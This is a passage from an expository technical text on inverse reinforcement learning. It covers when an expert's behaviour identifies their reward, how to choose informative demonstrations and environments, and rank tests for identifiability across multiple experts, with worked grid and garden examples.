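where Z adds up, over a trajectory, how much more of each feature the chosen actions lead to than the expert's average choice in the same states. Two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when H times their difference is zero. These directions form the kernel of H, and they prove that the kernel is the same whatever the weights. An observer can therefore check it at any convenient guess, without knowing the true weights.

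In the walk home, there is only one choice. If the walker takes the park with probability p, the same calculation gives

H = p(1 − p)ddᵀ/λ, with d = (1, −0.8, −0.2).

The kernel contains the two directions we already knew were unidentifiable, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −4). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for a 60/40 split, 0.09 for 90/10 and 0.01 for 99/1. As the walker gets closer to always choosing the better action, the function becomes flat even along d, and the equation gradually reduces to an inequality again.

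If the kernel contains only zero, the squared error in the weights, measured using H, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on this rate when the environment is deterministic and the model is correct. The estimated weights can still be far off along directions of low curvature.

### Other kinds of noise

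The result that the reward can be determined up to shaping depends on using entropy to represent the expert's preference for variety. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, shows that the result can fail if this preference takes another form or if the expert has to obey safety constraints.

To see why, we can replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities. This also encourages variety. With two actions, the better one then has probability

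p = 1/2 + gap/(2λ),

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the gap that an observer would infer under each model when λ = 1.

| Observed split | Entropy | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100/0 | Impossible | 1 or more |

With entropy, the marginal benefit of trying an action more often grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so the expert always tries every action. With the squared penalty, the expert drops an action completely once it is bad enough, which again leaves the observer with an inequality. Safety constraints can have a similar effect, as did the rule that capped how often an expert could choose the better action.

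The two columns also give different gaps for splits that are possible under both models. At 90/10, one gap is almost three times the other. With only one choice to observe, the record provides no evidence for one model over the other.

The preference inferred under the entropy model also depends on how the observer divides behaviour into actions, and a different division can reverse it. Suppose the walker takes the park six days out of ten, using the north gate on three of them and the south gate on the other three. If we treat the park as one action, its value is 0.41 higher than the road's. If we treat the gates as separate actions, each has a probability of 30% against the road's 40%, so each has a value 0.29 lower than the road's.

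### The noise scale

So far we have set λ to 1. The action probabilities depend only on Q/λ, so multiplying the reward and λ by the same number leaves them unchanged. For example, a 90/10 split could come from a careful walker with a slight preference (λ = 0.1 and a Q gap of 0.22) or a careless one with a strong preference (λ = 10 and a Q gap of 22). Van der Laan and colleagues therefore fix λ at 1 and measure rewards in units of λ.

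A single unknown scale doesn't affect comparisons within one person's reward. The garden visitor's weight on moving is −0.32 times the weight on sun whatever λ is. But we can't compare the strength of two people's preferences, because one may choose more carefully than the other.

The problem is worse if carefulness varies from place to place. Suppose the visitor's noise scale is 2 in the shade and 1 in the sun. The gap in the shade is then 2 × log 3 = 2.20, the same as in the sun, and the two equations give w(moving) = 0. The visitor may have seemed to dislike moving only because they were less careful in the shade.

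### Unknown planners

Even a model with a variable noise scale assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often. But people also plan badly in systematic ways, for example by ignoring distant consequences. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) define a planner as any rule that turns a reward into a policy. They show that an observer who knows only the expert's policy can't determine which planner and reward produced it.

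The garden visitor's probabilities fit at least three combinations:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead and prefers better actions | Sun 1.69, moving −0.55 |
| Considers only the immediate reward | log π |
| Looks ahead and prefers worse actions | Sun −1.69, moving 0.55 |

The third visitor hates the sun but sits in it because of a consistent tendency to choose badly. The first and third visitors have opposite preferences, so a helper who mistook one for the other would act against the visitor's wishes.

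Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest combination of planner and reward isn't enough to rule out the third explanation, even though it seems absurd. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. An explanation in which the expert does whatever the policy prescribes can even be simpler than the true one, because a realistic account of human planning has to include all our biases.

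They also show that watching the expert in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that prefers worse actions, paired with the reversed reward, behaves like the true expert in every environment. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions from outside the observed behaviour about what people want or how they plan.

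## Which demonstrations narrow the cone most

How informative an expert's behaviour is can depend on where the expert starts. In the six-cell grid, a walk along the bottom row leaves a cone twice as wide as a walk from the top right corner does. Suppose a strictly optimal expert knows the weights and wants to teach them to a learner while showing as little as possible. The expert can choose the starting states but must still act optimally.

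### Measuring the cone's volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) measures the learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of the weight cone. Since a cone is unbounded, the paper restricts each weight to a fixed range. It then draws random points from the resulting box and computes the share that satisfies every inequality from the demonstrations so far. The teaching algorithm tries each starting state, adds the trajectory that lowers this share most, and repeats.

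In the six-cell grid the box is a square, so we can calculate the shares exactly.

| Start of the demonstration | Share of the box that remains |
|---|---|
| Bottom left | 50% |
| Grey | 24% |
| Bottom middle or bottom right | 12.5% |
| Top right | 4.9% |

The algorithm would pick the top right corner, and no second trajectory would reduce the share further.

On Cakmak and Lopes's own maps, the algorithm chose starting points where the expert faced a close decision. On one map, the expert can take a short route over dark ground, which carries a higher penalty, or a long route over light ground. The algorithm chose a starting point where the two routes are about equally good. Each inequality w·d ≥ 0 cuts the space of weights along a plane whose distance from the true weights is w·d divided by the length of d. So when the expert's margin w·d is small, the cut passes close to the true weights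 and tends to remove more of the wrong ones. With random starting points, a learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on this map, and about 8 times as many on another.

Cakmak and Lopes also prove a guarantee for greedy choice. For any fixed number of demonstrations, greedy choice removes at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the volume that the best set of that size would remove. They state the guarantee for the negative of the volume that remains, but that version would make greedy choice better than the best possible choice. Even the correct version is weak, because greedy choice might still leave 37% of the box when the best set would remove 99%.

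### How the volume can reach zero too early

Volume is a poor measure when the demonstrations include two tied actions in the same state, because the tie flattens the cone to zero volume even if the reward can still vary in many dimensions. Brown and Niekum point out that a greedy algorithm favours such ties. Once the teacher has shown one of the tied actions, showing the other reduces the volume to zero, so the algorithm picks it next. In their example grid, the algorithm then stops before the learner has any evidence of how red cells compare with grey ones or has seen what to do in the upper right corner.

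Random sampling can cause the same problem without any ties. Suppose eight feature weights are all known to be negative, and their order from best to worst is also known. The weights that satisfy these conditions fill 1/(2⁸ × 8!) of the box, or about one part in 10.3 million. Ten million random points would all miss this region 38% of the time, and the algorithm would then report no uncertainty, even though the worst feature could be slightly worse than the next or a hundred times worse.

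### Covering the sides of the cone

Brown and Niekum avoid measuring volume. Only some of the inequalities form sides of the cone, and the teacher has to show choices that produce each of these. This is a set cover problem, where we have a list of items and a collection of sets, and want the fewest sets that together contain every item. The items are the inequalities left after pruning, and each trajectory is a set. The algorithm has four steps:

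1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, and its feature counts.
2. List the difference vectors for every state and rejected action, scale them to length one, and prune the redundant ones.
3. Follow the policy from each starting state, and record which of the remaining vectors the trajectory produces.
4. Pick the trajectory that adds the most vectors not yet covered, and repeat until none is missing.

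The six-cell grid has two constraints to cover, w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The trajectory from the top right corner covers both, so the algorithm stops after one demonstration.

The first move of that trajectory, down instead of left, covers both items by itself, but only if the learner knows how the expert would continue after every possible move. A learner who saw only that move would also accept weights of (1, 0), which make moving down as good as any other way of staying on white cells.

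Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. The learner then looked for the maximum-likelihood weights and planned with them.

| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
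| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Covering | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 0.97 |
| Covering without pruning | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stops too early, and each tenfold increase in samples added only about 1.5 pairs before it stopped. Ties are one cause, but the method also stopped too early on a 6×6 grid with ten or more features and a deterministic teacher, who never shows two actions in the same state.

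Random pairs gave a much lower loss than the volume method, probably because there were twice as many. Most of the covering method's advantage in policy loss therefore comes from showing enough pairs. Its choice of pairs also matters, since it reduced wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.67% with about as many pairs as random choice. Pruning cut the pairs by almost three quarters with little effect on the result.

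Brown and Niekum call their algorithm a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations, but that factor applies to how many inequalities a fixed number of demonstrations covers. To cover all the inequalities, by the standard bound, greedy choice needs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the minimum number of demonstrations, where m is the most inequalities that any one demonstration covers. For m = 10, this factor is about 2.9.

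### Learners who choose what to ask

The covering method requires the expert's policy, so a learner can't use it to choose queries. It can serve as a benchmark for active IRL, in which the learner queries the expert. Brown and Niekum tested three ways of choosing queries on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features. Each query named a state, and the expert responded with an optimal 20-step trajectory from there.

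| The learner asks about | Result |
|---|---|
| The state where the expert's action is most uncertain, measured by entropy | No better than random queries in the long run |
| The trajectory likely to change its beliefs about the reward most | Better than entropy for later queries |
| The state where its own policy has the highest 95th-percentile loss | Better than entropy for later queries, and close to the covering method |

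All three did about equally well for the first few queries. A learner might do better than the covering method, which chooses greedily and may miss the best sequence.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows why such rules can fail with a softly optimal expert. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. The learner already knows which is better, but a rule based on entropy may still request a demonstration there because the exact choice frequencies are uncertain. A related rule for whole trajectories kept requesting demonstrations from a jail cell that the agent can't leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choices always look unpredictable. The rule based on high losses can also select the wrong state, since a loss from one starting state may come from a decision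 much later on the path.

Bajgar and colleagues instead request the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether the learner's chosen actions are right. On 10×10 grids with two starting states, a version of their method that gives more weight to frequently visited states eliminated the policy loss by query 50 and clearly outperformed the high-loss rule. On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the high-loss rule did about as well as their method.

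### What the choice of demonstration reveals

A learner who knows that the expert is teaching can also draw conclusions from what the expert chose to show. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small Markov chain of orange, white and black states, with two actions in each. Several policies agree with the teacher's one short demonstration, and ordinary Bayesian IRL treats them as equally likely. But if the teacher liked black best, a walk from the leftmost state to the rightmost would have been a better lesson. Since the teacher didn't show that walk, the learner can infer that black is probably not the favourite. The most likely explanation is that the teacher likes orange and black equally, and both more than white.

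The BIO-IRL algorithm multiplies the usual likelihood of a reward by exp(−λ × gap). The gap is the difference between how closely the demonstrations match the sides of the cone under that reward and how closely the same number of trajectories chosen by the covering method would match them. A larger λ means the learner is more confident that the expert is teaching, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL.

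In the six-cell grid, this reasoning can rule out nearly half the cone. Suppose the learner sees a single walk along the bottom row. A teacher with weights of (−1, −3) could have covered both sides of the cone by starting in the top right corner, so would not have chosen this walk. A teacher with weights of (−1, −2) would cross grey from the top right. That teacher needs two demonstrations, and the bottom row could be one of them. The learner therefore concludes that grey is between 1 and 2.539 times as bad as white, which reduces the cone from 12.5% of directions to 6.5%. But if the expert wasn't teaching and happened to start in the bottom row, the true weights may be among those the learner has ruled out.

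Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, with 50 random rewards. BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The test favoured BIO-IRL, because the covering method produced the demonstrations and BIO-IRL assumes that kind of teacher.

People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 58 people cross a grid where some coloured tiles were safe and others lost them points. Some just did the task, while others knew that a learner would watch. The second group walked over more kinds of safe tile and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first. Stepping on a coloured tile when a white one would do is good evidence that the colour is safe. An ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which did not model teaching, learned the rewards better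 from the second group's walks than from the first's.

But few people teach optimally. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to choose informative demonstrations on their maps. Only 5 of the 40 who received no advice found an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who were told to show choices between good alternatives. In the task where dark ground carried ten times the penalty of light ground, the average uncertainty was 54% of the box without advice and 30% with it, while the best demonstration would have left 0.06%. A learner that assumes an optimal teacher would infer too much from most of these demonstrations.

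Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people, unlike the algorithms, compare a demonstration with the few alternatives they expected rather than with every single deviation. They chose demonstrations that contradicted those expectations and tested them with 216 participants. Scores on difficult questions rose from 37% to 44%, but scores on easy ones fell from 90% to 83%.

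### Demonstrations and other feedback

A teacher could also rank trajectories or correct the learner. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe each piece of feedback by the set of rewards it allows. Combining several pieces leaves only the rewards in every set, so we can compare kinds of feedback by how much they leave. Larian and colleagues compared four kinds this way, assuming the teacher makes no mistakes.

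| Feedback | What the resulting inequalities compare |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The expert's action with every alternative, in each state on the path |
| Comparison | Any two trajectories |
| Correction | The agent's trajectory with a better one from the same start |
| Stop | Carrying on with staying in place from then on |

In a 2×3 grid with two features and randomly drawn queries, demonstrations left the smallest region after five queries, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. The order was the same for every number of queries tested, from 1 to 20, although by 15 comparisons left a region nearly as small as demonstrations did. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

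Demonstrations narrow the cone quickly at first because each one produces many inequalities, while other kinds of data produce one each. But a demonstration only shows that the demonstrated plan is at least as good as the others, so it gives no direct information about which of two bad plans is worse.

We can see the value of that information in the six-cell grid with weights of (−1, −3). All possible demonstrations together establish only that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white. Now ask the expert to compare two bad plans from the top right corner: crossing grey, or bumping into the wall once and then going round. Crossing earns −4.51 and the delayed detour earns −4.69, so the expert prefers to cross. This gives

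1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁ ≥ 4.686w₀, so w₁ ≥ 3.195w₀.

Grey is therefore at most 3.195 times as bad as white. The teacher can get the lower limit of 2.539 by comparing crossing with going round immediately. These two comparisons leave 1.1% of directions, whereas all the demonstrations the grid allows together leave 6.0%. The teacher can lower the upper limit to 3.002 by comparing a plan that spends two steps on grey with one that waits six steps before going round.

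With only two queries, a teacher who chooses comparisons well can do better than one who gives demonstrations. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations have the advantage when there are few queries, but their finding applies to random queries.

### When comparisons are strictly better

Larian and colleagues state that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of weights than unlimited demonstrations. Their proof treats a demonstration as a set of comparisons between an optimal trajectory and others from the same start. A teacher who ranks all trajectories makes these comparisons too, so weights that fit the full ranking also fit the demonstrations. The proof then takes two suboptimal trajectories, one better than the other. If the demonstrations don't determine their order, some weights fit every demonstration but rank this pair wrongly, and comparisons exclude those weights.

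The strict inequality holds only if the demonstrations leave at least one ordering undetermined, a condition that appears only in the paper's appendix. The condition fails when a task has one starting state and two possible trajectories, because a demonstration and a comparison then give the same inequality. It can also fail when there is a single feature, because one demonstration may determine the sign of its weight, which settles every comparison. The undetermined ordering must also be a strict preference, because the paper's definition of the comparison region leaves out ties.

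Ties can reverse the result. Suppose the only two trajectories are equally good but have different feature counts. An expert who demonstrates both restricts the weights to a plane, while comparisons that record only strict preferences rule out nothing. The appendix's condition excludes this case by requiring the wrongly ordered weights to have positive volume. Letting the teacher report a tie would also solve the problem.

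The paper makes the same claim about corrections and stops, and this claim also holds only under certain conditions. If there is only one starting state, corrections can compare any two trajectories, so they are just as informative as comparisons. The proof for stops assumes that the teacher could also have ranked the halted trajectory, in which the agent stays in place for ever. If the agent normally has to keep moving, no such trajectory exists, and a stop may give information that no ranking of the possible trajectories would.

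## Observing the expert in several environments

Together, all the optimal demonstrations in the six-cell grid leave 6.0% of directions possible. Repeating them can't reduce this share, because the same expert in the same environment produces the same inequalities. To get new inequalities from behaviour alone, the observer has to change the environment.

Suppose the expert's weights are (−1, −3). In the version of the grid with a longer detour, going round is worthwhile only if grey is at least 3.79 times as bad as white, so this expert crosses. That choice gives an upper limit on the ratio, which no demonstration in the original grid could provide. From the two choices together, we know that grey is between 2.539 and 3.79 times as bad as white, which leaves 1.9% of directions.

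Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. An expert with weights of (−1, −2) crosses grey at γ = 0.9, so grey is at most 2.539 times as bad as white. At γ = 0.5 the same expert goes around it, so grey is at least 1.375 times as bad. The second observation reduces the cone from 6.5% of directions to 4.0%. An observer might see such a change when rising interest rates lead a firm to discount later profits more heavily.

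### Experiments on an optimal expert

Amin and Singh studied how much an observer could learn about the expert's reward by choosing the environments. In their least restrictive setting, the observer can choose any transition probabilities over a fixed set of states and sees the expert's full policy for each choice. The reward depends only on the state.

The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the best state. The observer pairs the states and, in each state, lets the expert either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. The expert's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Since a policy specifies an action in every state, one experiment compares all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

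In the second stage, the expert chooses in each remaining state s between staying there for ever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. The expert stays if

R(s) ≥ αR(worst) + (1 − α)R(best).

The discount factor cancels because both options start at the next step and last forever. After each answer, the observer halves the range of possible values for R(s), and can do this for all states in parallel.

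We can try this on the walker's rewards, which are 0 at the junction, 0.2 in the park, −0.5 on the road and 1 at home. The tournaments identify home as the best state and the road as the worst. The expert then makes the following choices in three rounds of gambles.

| Chance of home in the gamble | Expected reward of the gamble | Choice at the junction | Choice in the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | Gamble | Gamble |
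| 1/4 | −0.125 | Stay | Stay |
| 3/8 | 0.0625 | Gamble | Stay |

On a scale where the road is 0 and home is 1, the junction must be between 0.25 and 0.375, and the park between 0.375 and 0.5. Their true positions are 0.33 and 0.47. Each further round halves the ranges.

The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an accuracy of ε. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the observer needs about ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles.

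No experiment can determine the reward's scale or zero point, or rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity.

Few observers can choose transitions this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a given set of environments. For each environment, their greedy rule finds the smallest volume that the expert's behaviour could remove from the feasible set, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. If the best strategy can guarantee to remove a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the initial volume of the feasible set. If ε is 1% of V, this is about 4.6n experiments.

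They tested the rule on 10×10 mazes. The observer could choose the walls but could not, for example, make a step lead to the opposite corner. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had a reward of 0. The table shows the largest error in any square's inferred reward.

| Choice of mazes | Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
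| Random, better of two methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze result is the best from 100 random mazes and several sparsity penalties, yet its error is five times the reward of the smaller prizes. Most of the improvement therefore comes from observing the expert in more than one maze. Choosing the mazes well reduces the error further, even though the greedy rule picked from only ten random candidates in each round.

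### Repeated tasks with known rewards

Amin, Jiang and Singh extended this work in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, and the person also has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as a concern for safety. When the agent acts in a way that the person would not, the person demonstrates what it should have done.

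The known rewards give the observer a unit of measurement. Suppose a walker values the park route 0.4 more than the road. They would take the road for a payment worth 0.5 but not for one worth 0.3. The observer can infer from those two choices that the walker prefers the park by between 0.3 and 0.5. Rescaling the unknown reward would change how it compares with the payment, so only the added constant remains ambiguous.

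### Two softly optimal experts

If the expert is softly optimal, one environment already determines the reward up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues show that a second environment can usually remove the shaping term as well. Each environment gives its own expression for the same reward, so for every state and action

λ log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁P₁V₁ = λ log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂P₂V₂.

This gives |S||A| equations for the 2|S| unknown values of V₁ and V₂. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if constants are the only rewards that are shaping terms in both environments. Formally, the equation

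W₁ − γ₁P₁W₁ = W₂ − γ₂P₂W₂

must have no solutions except constant functions W₁ and W₂. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing.

We can do the calculation for the garden with λ = 1. At γ = 0.8, the visitor moves from the shade to the sun 75% of the time and stays in the sun 90% of the time. Suppose we also see a less patient visitor with the same reward and γ = 0.5, for whom the figures are 60.3% and 82.0%. Let D₁ and D₂ be the extra value of being in the sun for the two visitors. The reward for moving to the sun, minus the reward for staying in the shade, must be the same for both:

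log(0.75/0.25) − 0.8D₁ = log(0.603/0.397) − 0.5D₂.

So must the reward for staying in the sun, minus the reward for staying in the shade:

log(0.90/0.25) + 0.2D₁ = log(0.820/0.397) + 0.5D₂.

Rearranging these gives

0.8D₁ − 0.5D₂ = 0.681

0.2D₁ − 0.5D₂ = −0.555,

so D₁ = 2.06. If we set the reward for staying in the shade to zero, the other rewards are −0.55 for moving to the sun, 1.69 for staying there and 1.14 for returning to the shade. These are the true rewards, and we found them without using features or an anchor action.

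The next table shows how the second visitor excludes the other rewards that fitted the first one perfectly.

| Reward inferred from the patient visitor | Predicted moves to the sun at γ = 0.5 | Predicted stays in the sun at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 60% | 82% |
| log π | 75% | 90% |
| Staying put assumed to earn 0 | 96% | 99% |

We can also use the frequencies to check the assumption that the two visitors share a reward. For each visitor, we subtract the gap in action value on the shady bench from the gap on the sunny one. The values of future states cancel, so the result must be the same for both visitors if they have the same reward and noise scale. Here it is 1.10 for both, which is consistent with the assumption.

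The shared noise scale also lets the observer recover more here than in Amin and Singh's experiments, where the reward's scale remained unknown. Fixing λ at 1 sets that scale, but the calculation will give the wrong reward if the less patient visitor is also more careless.

### A rank test

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the value-distinguishing condition into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and 2|S| columns. The left half of the matrix is I − γ₁P₁ and the right half is I − γ₂P₂. For the garden, the matrix is as follows.

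| Row | V₁(shade) | V₁(sun) | V₂(shade) | V₂(sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in shade | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Move to sun | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stay in sun | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return to shade | −0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Five times the sum of the first two columns equals twice the sum of the last two. This dependence corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. Every such matrix has a similar dependence, so its rank is at most 2|S| − 1. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum, as it does in the garden, where the rank is 3.

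The test is simpler when only the discount factor changes. The differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into one matrix, must have rank |S| − 1. This is also the condition for recovering a state-only reward from a single environment, so the knight on the chessboard fails this test too.

Rolland and colleagues give a three-state example in which two discount factors aren't enough. The table shows the probabilities of each next state.

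| Current state | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

The expert's choice never affects the probability of going to state 3, so the rank with two discount factors is only 4, but the observer needs 5. A third discount factor adds three columns and raises the rank to 8, the maximum for three experts. The observer can then recover the reward up to a constant.

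The third discount factor helps only because the probability of going to state 3 differs between state 1 (0.3) and state 2 (0.2). If the two probabilities were equal, whether the expert is in state 3 would be an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough when the state includes such a variable. Weather is a typical example. Adding 5 to the reward for every rainy state would be a shaping term in any environment where the expert can't influence the weather. The colour of the knight's square is also exogenous, since it changes at every move whatever the knight does.

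Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features can remove this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states and two levels of randomness, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment. The test for features requires a rank of 803, which the model reached, so the observer could recover the weights exactly.

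Without structure of this kind, two environments are usually enough. The rank reached its maximum of 35 in all 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions. On a 10×10 grid, changing either the discount factor or the share of random moves (from 20% to 40%) was enough. Cao and colleagues ran a similar simulation with ten states and five actions. At γ = 0.95 alone, six runs from different starting points all reproduced the policy but failed to recover the reward. Adding observations at γ = 0.25 recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

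Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The garden would also pass with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.79, but the two equations for D₁ and D₂ would be almost the same. An error of 0.01 on the right-hand side of the first equation would change D₁ by 0.21, compared with 0.02 when the second discount factor is 0.5. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to such errors.

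Errors in the transition probabilities can also make a matrix pass the test when it should fail, because they can raise its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore provide a safer version, which requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix in the spectral norm. In the garden this singular value is 0.25, so the test is reliable for errors below about 0.16.

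### Layouts and the span of feature differences

With linear features, even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave some directions of the weights unidentified. Larian and colleagues use this to give a condition under which a second environment helps. Let L₁ be the span of all differences in feature counts between possible trajectories in the first environment, and let L₂ be the corresponding span for the second. If L₂ contains a direction outside L₁, no amount of feedback from the first environment can identify the true weights w.

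The proof constructs weights that fit the first environment and fail in the second. Take a vector in L₂ that is not in L₁, and subtract its projection onto L₁. The remainder u is orthogonal to every difference in the first environment, so adding a multiple of u to w changes no comparison there. But u is not orthogonal to everything in L₂. After reversing the sign of u if necessary, we can find a difference Δ in the second environment with w·Δ ≥ 0 and u·Δ < 0. The weights w + εu then give the wrong answer to this comparison whenever

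ε > w·Δ/|u·Δ|.

In the walk home, u = (1, 1, 1) is one such direction. With the true weights (0.2, −0.5, 1), the back alley is the better route once the park closes. Adding 0.2u gives (0.4, −0.3, 1.2). These weights still make the park better than the old road by exactly 0.4, but they make the green, busy main road better than the alley. Adding εu has the same effect for any ε above 0.15.

Larian and colleagues show that layout matters using two small grids that have the same white and grey features and the same true reward weights. All the weights that fit the expert's behaviour in the first grid also fit it in the second, but some that fit in the second do not fit in the first. A learner taught only in the second grid may therefore act badly in the first, while one taught in the first can do well in both.

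They attribute this to different spans, but with two features, any two grids whose cones are narrower than a half-plane have the same span. A cone that narrow needs difference vectors in at least two directions, and these span the whole plane. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such grids. Their cones differ because the expert chooses between more closely matched options in one grid than in the other.

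We can see this by moving the grey cell in the six-cell grid to the top right corner, so that the top middle cell becomes white. Every white cell now has a shortest route to the finish that avoids grey. The most informative choice is in the bottom right corner, where going up through grey takes as many moves as going left. The cone is therefore

w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀,

which covers 12.5% of directions and contains the whole of the original 6.0% cone. Both grids have difference vectors that span the plane, but only the original has a detour. Weights of (−1, −2) fit the new grid, yet in the original they would make an agent cross grey from the top right corner.

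Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, and their results suggest that such differences are common. They attribute the wider cones in grids with more grey cells to optimal trajectories having more similar feature counts.

### Choosing environments before demonstrations

Larian and colleagues also extended the covering method for choosing demonstrations to several environments. The teacher knows the true weights and lists every distinct constraint that feedback in the training environments could produce. Their method, HSCOT, first picks environments greedily until they can produce every constraint on the list. It then picks demonstrations or other feedback within those environments until the chosen feedback produces them all.

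The main test used 50 grids of 6×6 cells with the same reward weights but different layouts and transitions. The researchers held out ten grids and taught the learner in the other 40. They compared HSCOT with a teacher that spread the same number of queries at random across the environments. The learner then chose weights by a maximum-margin method, and the researchers measured its average policy loss on the ten held-out grids. They repeated the procedure ten times.

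HSCOT reduced the loss on the held-out grids to zero with each of the four kinds of feedback, while random teaching left a substantial loss every time. HSCOT also covered every constraint on the list, while random teaching covered only a small fraction. With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 grids and random teaching used 5.2, so HSCOT's advantage didn't come from seeing more environments.

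In a second set of tasks, where the agent had to avoid lava, HSCOT's average held-out loss was close to zero. Stops were less reliable than the other three kinds of feedback. In one set of 50 lava environments, the average loss was 0.188 with stops and zero with the others.

This is good evidence that a few well-chosen environments can be enough for new ones of the same kind. It is weaker evidence for choosing the environments first, because the random teacher chose neither environments nor queries carefully. A teacher who chose queries well in randomly selected environments would have been a better comparison. The held-out grids also came from the same generator as the training grids, so the test doesn't show what would happen in very different environments.

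### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An observer who wants to predict behaviour in a particular new environment may not need to recover the reward up to a constant. If the experts are softly optimal, their behaviour determines the reward up to adding rewards that are shaping terms in every observed environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that this ambiguity does not affect predictions in the new environment exactly when all of these added rewards are shaping terms there too. Seeing an expert in the new environment would then add no information about the reward. In the rank test, this condition requires that adding the new environment to the matrix raise its rank by exactly |S|.

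Rolland and colleagues tried this on a 10×10 grid where a random wind, blowing in one of four directions, pushed the agent an extra step. The wind is exogenous, so the observer could never recover the whole reward. But after seeing four experts under different wind patterns, the observer could train an agent that acted optimally under a new pattern, and a fifth expert added nothing. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

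By the same reasoning, not knowing the reward for rain does no harm in a new garden, because the visitor can't influence the weather there either. It would matter if the visitor could choose between a rainy town and a dry one, since the weather would no longer be exogenous.

A reward can also transfer to a new discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that if the transition matrix of one action commutes with those of all the others, a reward inferred from experts with two discount factors gives optimal behaviour at any other. The three-state example fails both this condition and the transfer test, so a reward that fits both experts in that example may still give the wrong behaviour at a third discount factor.

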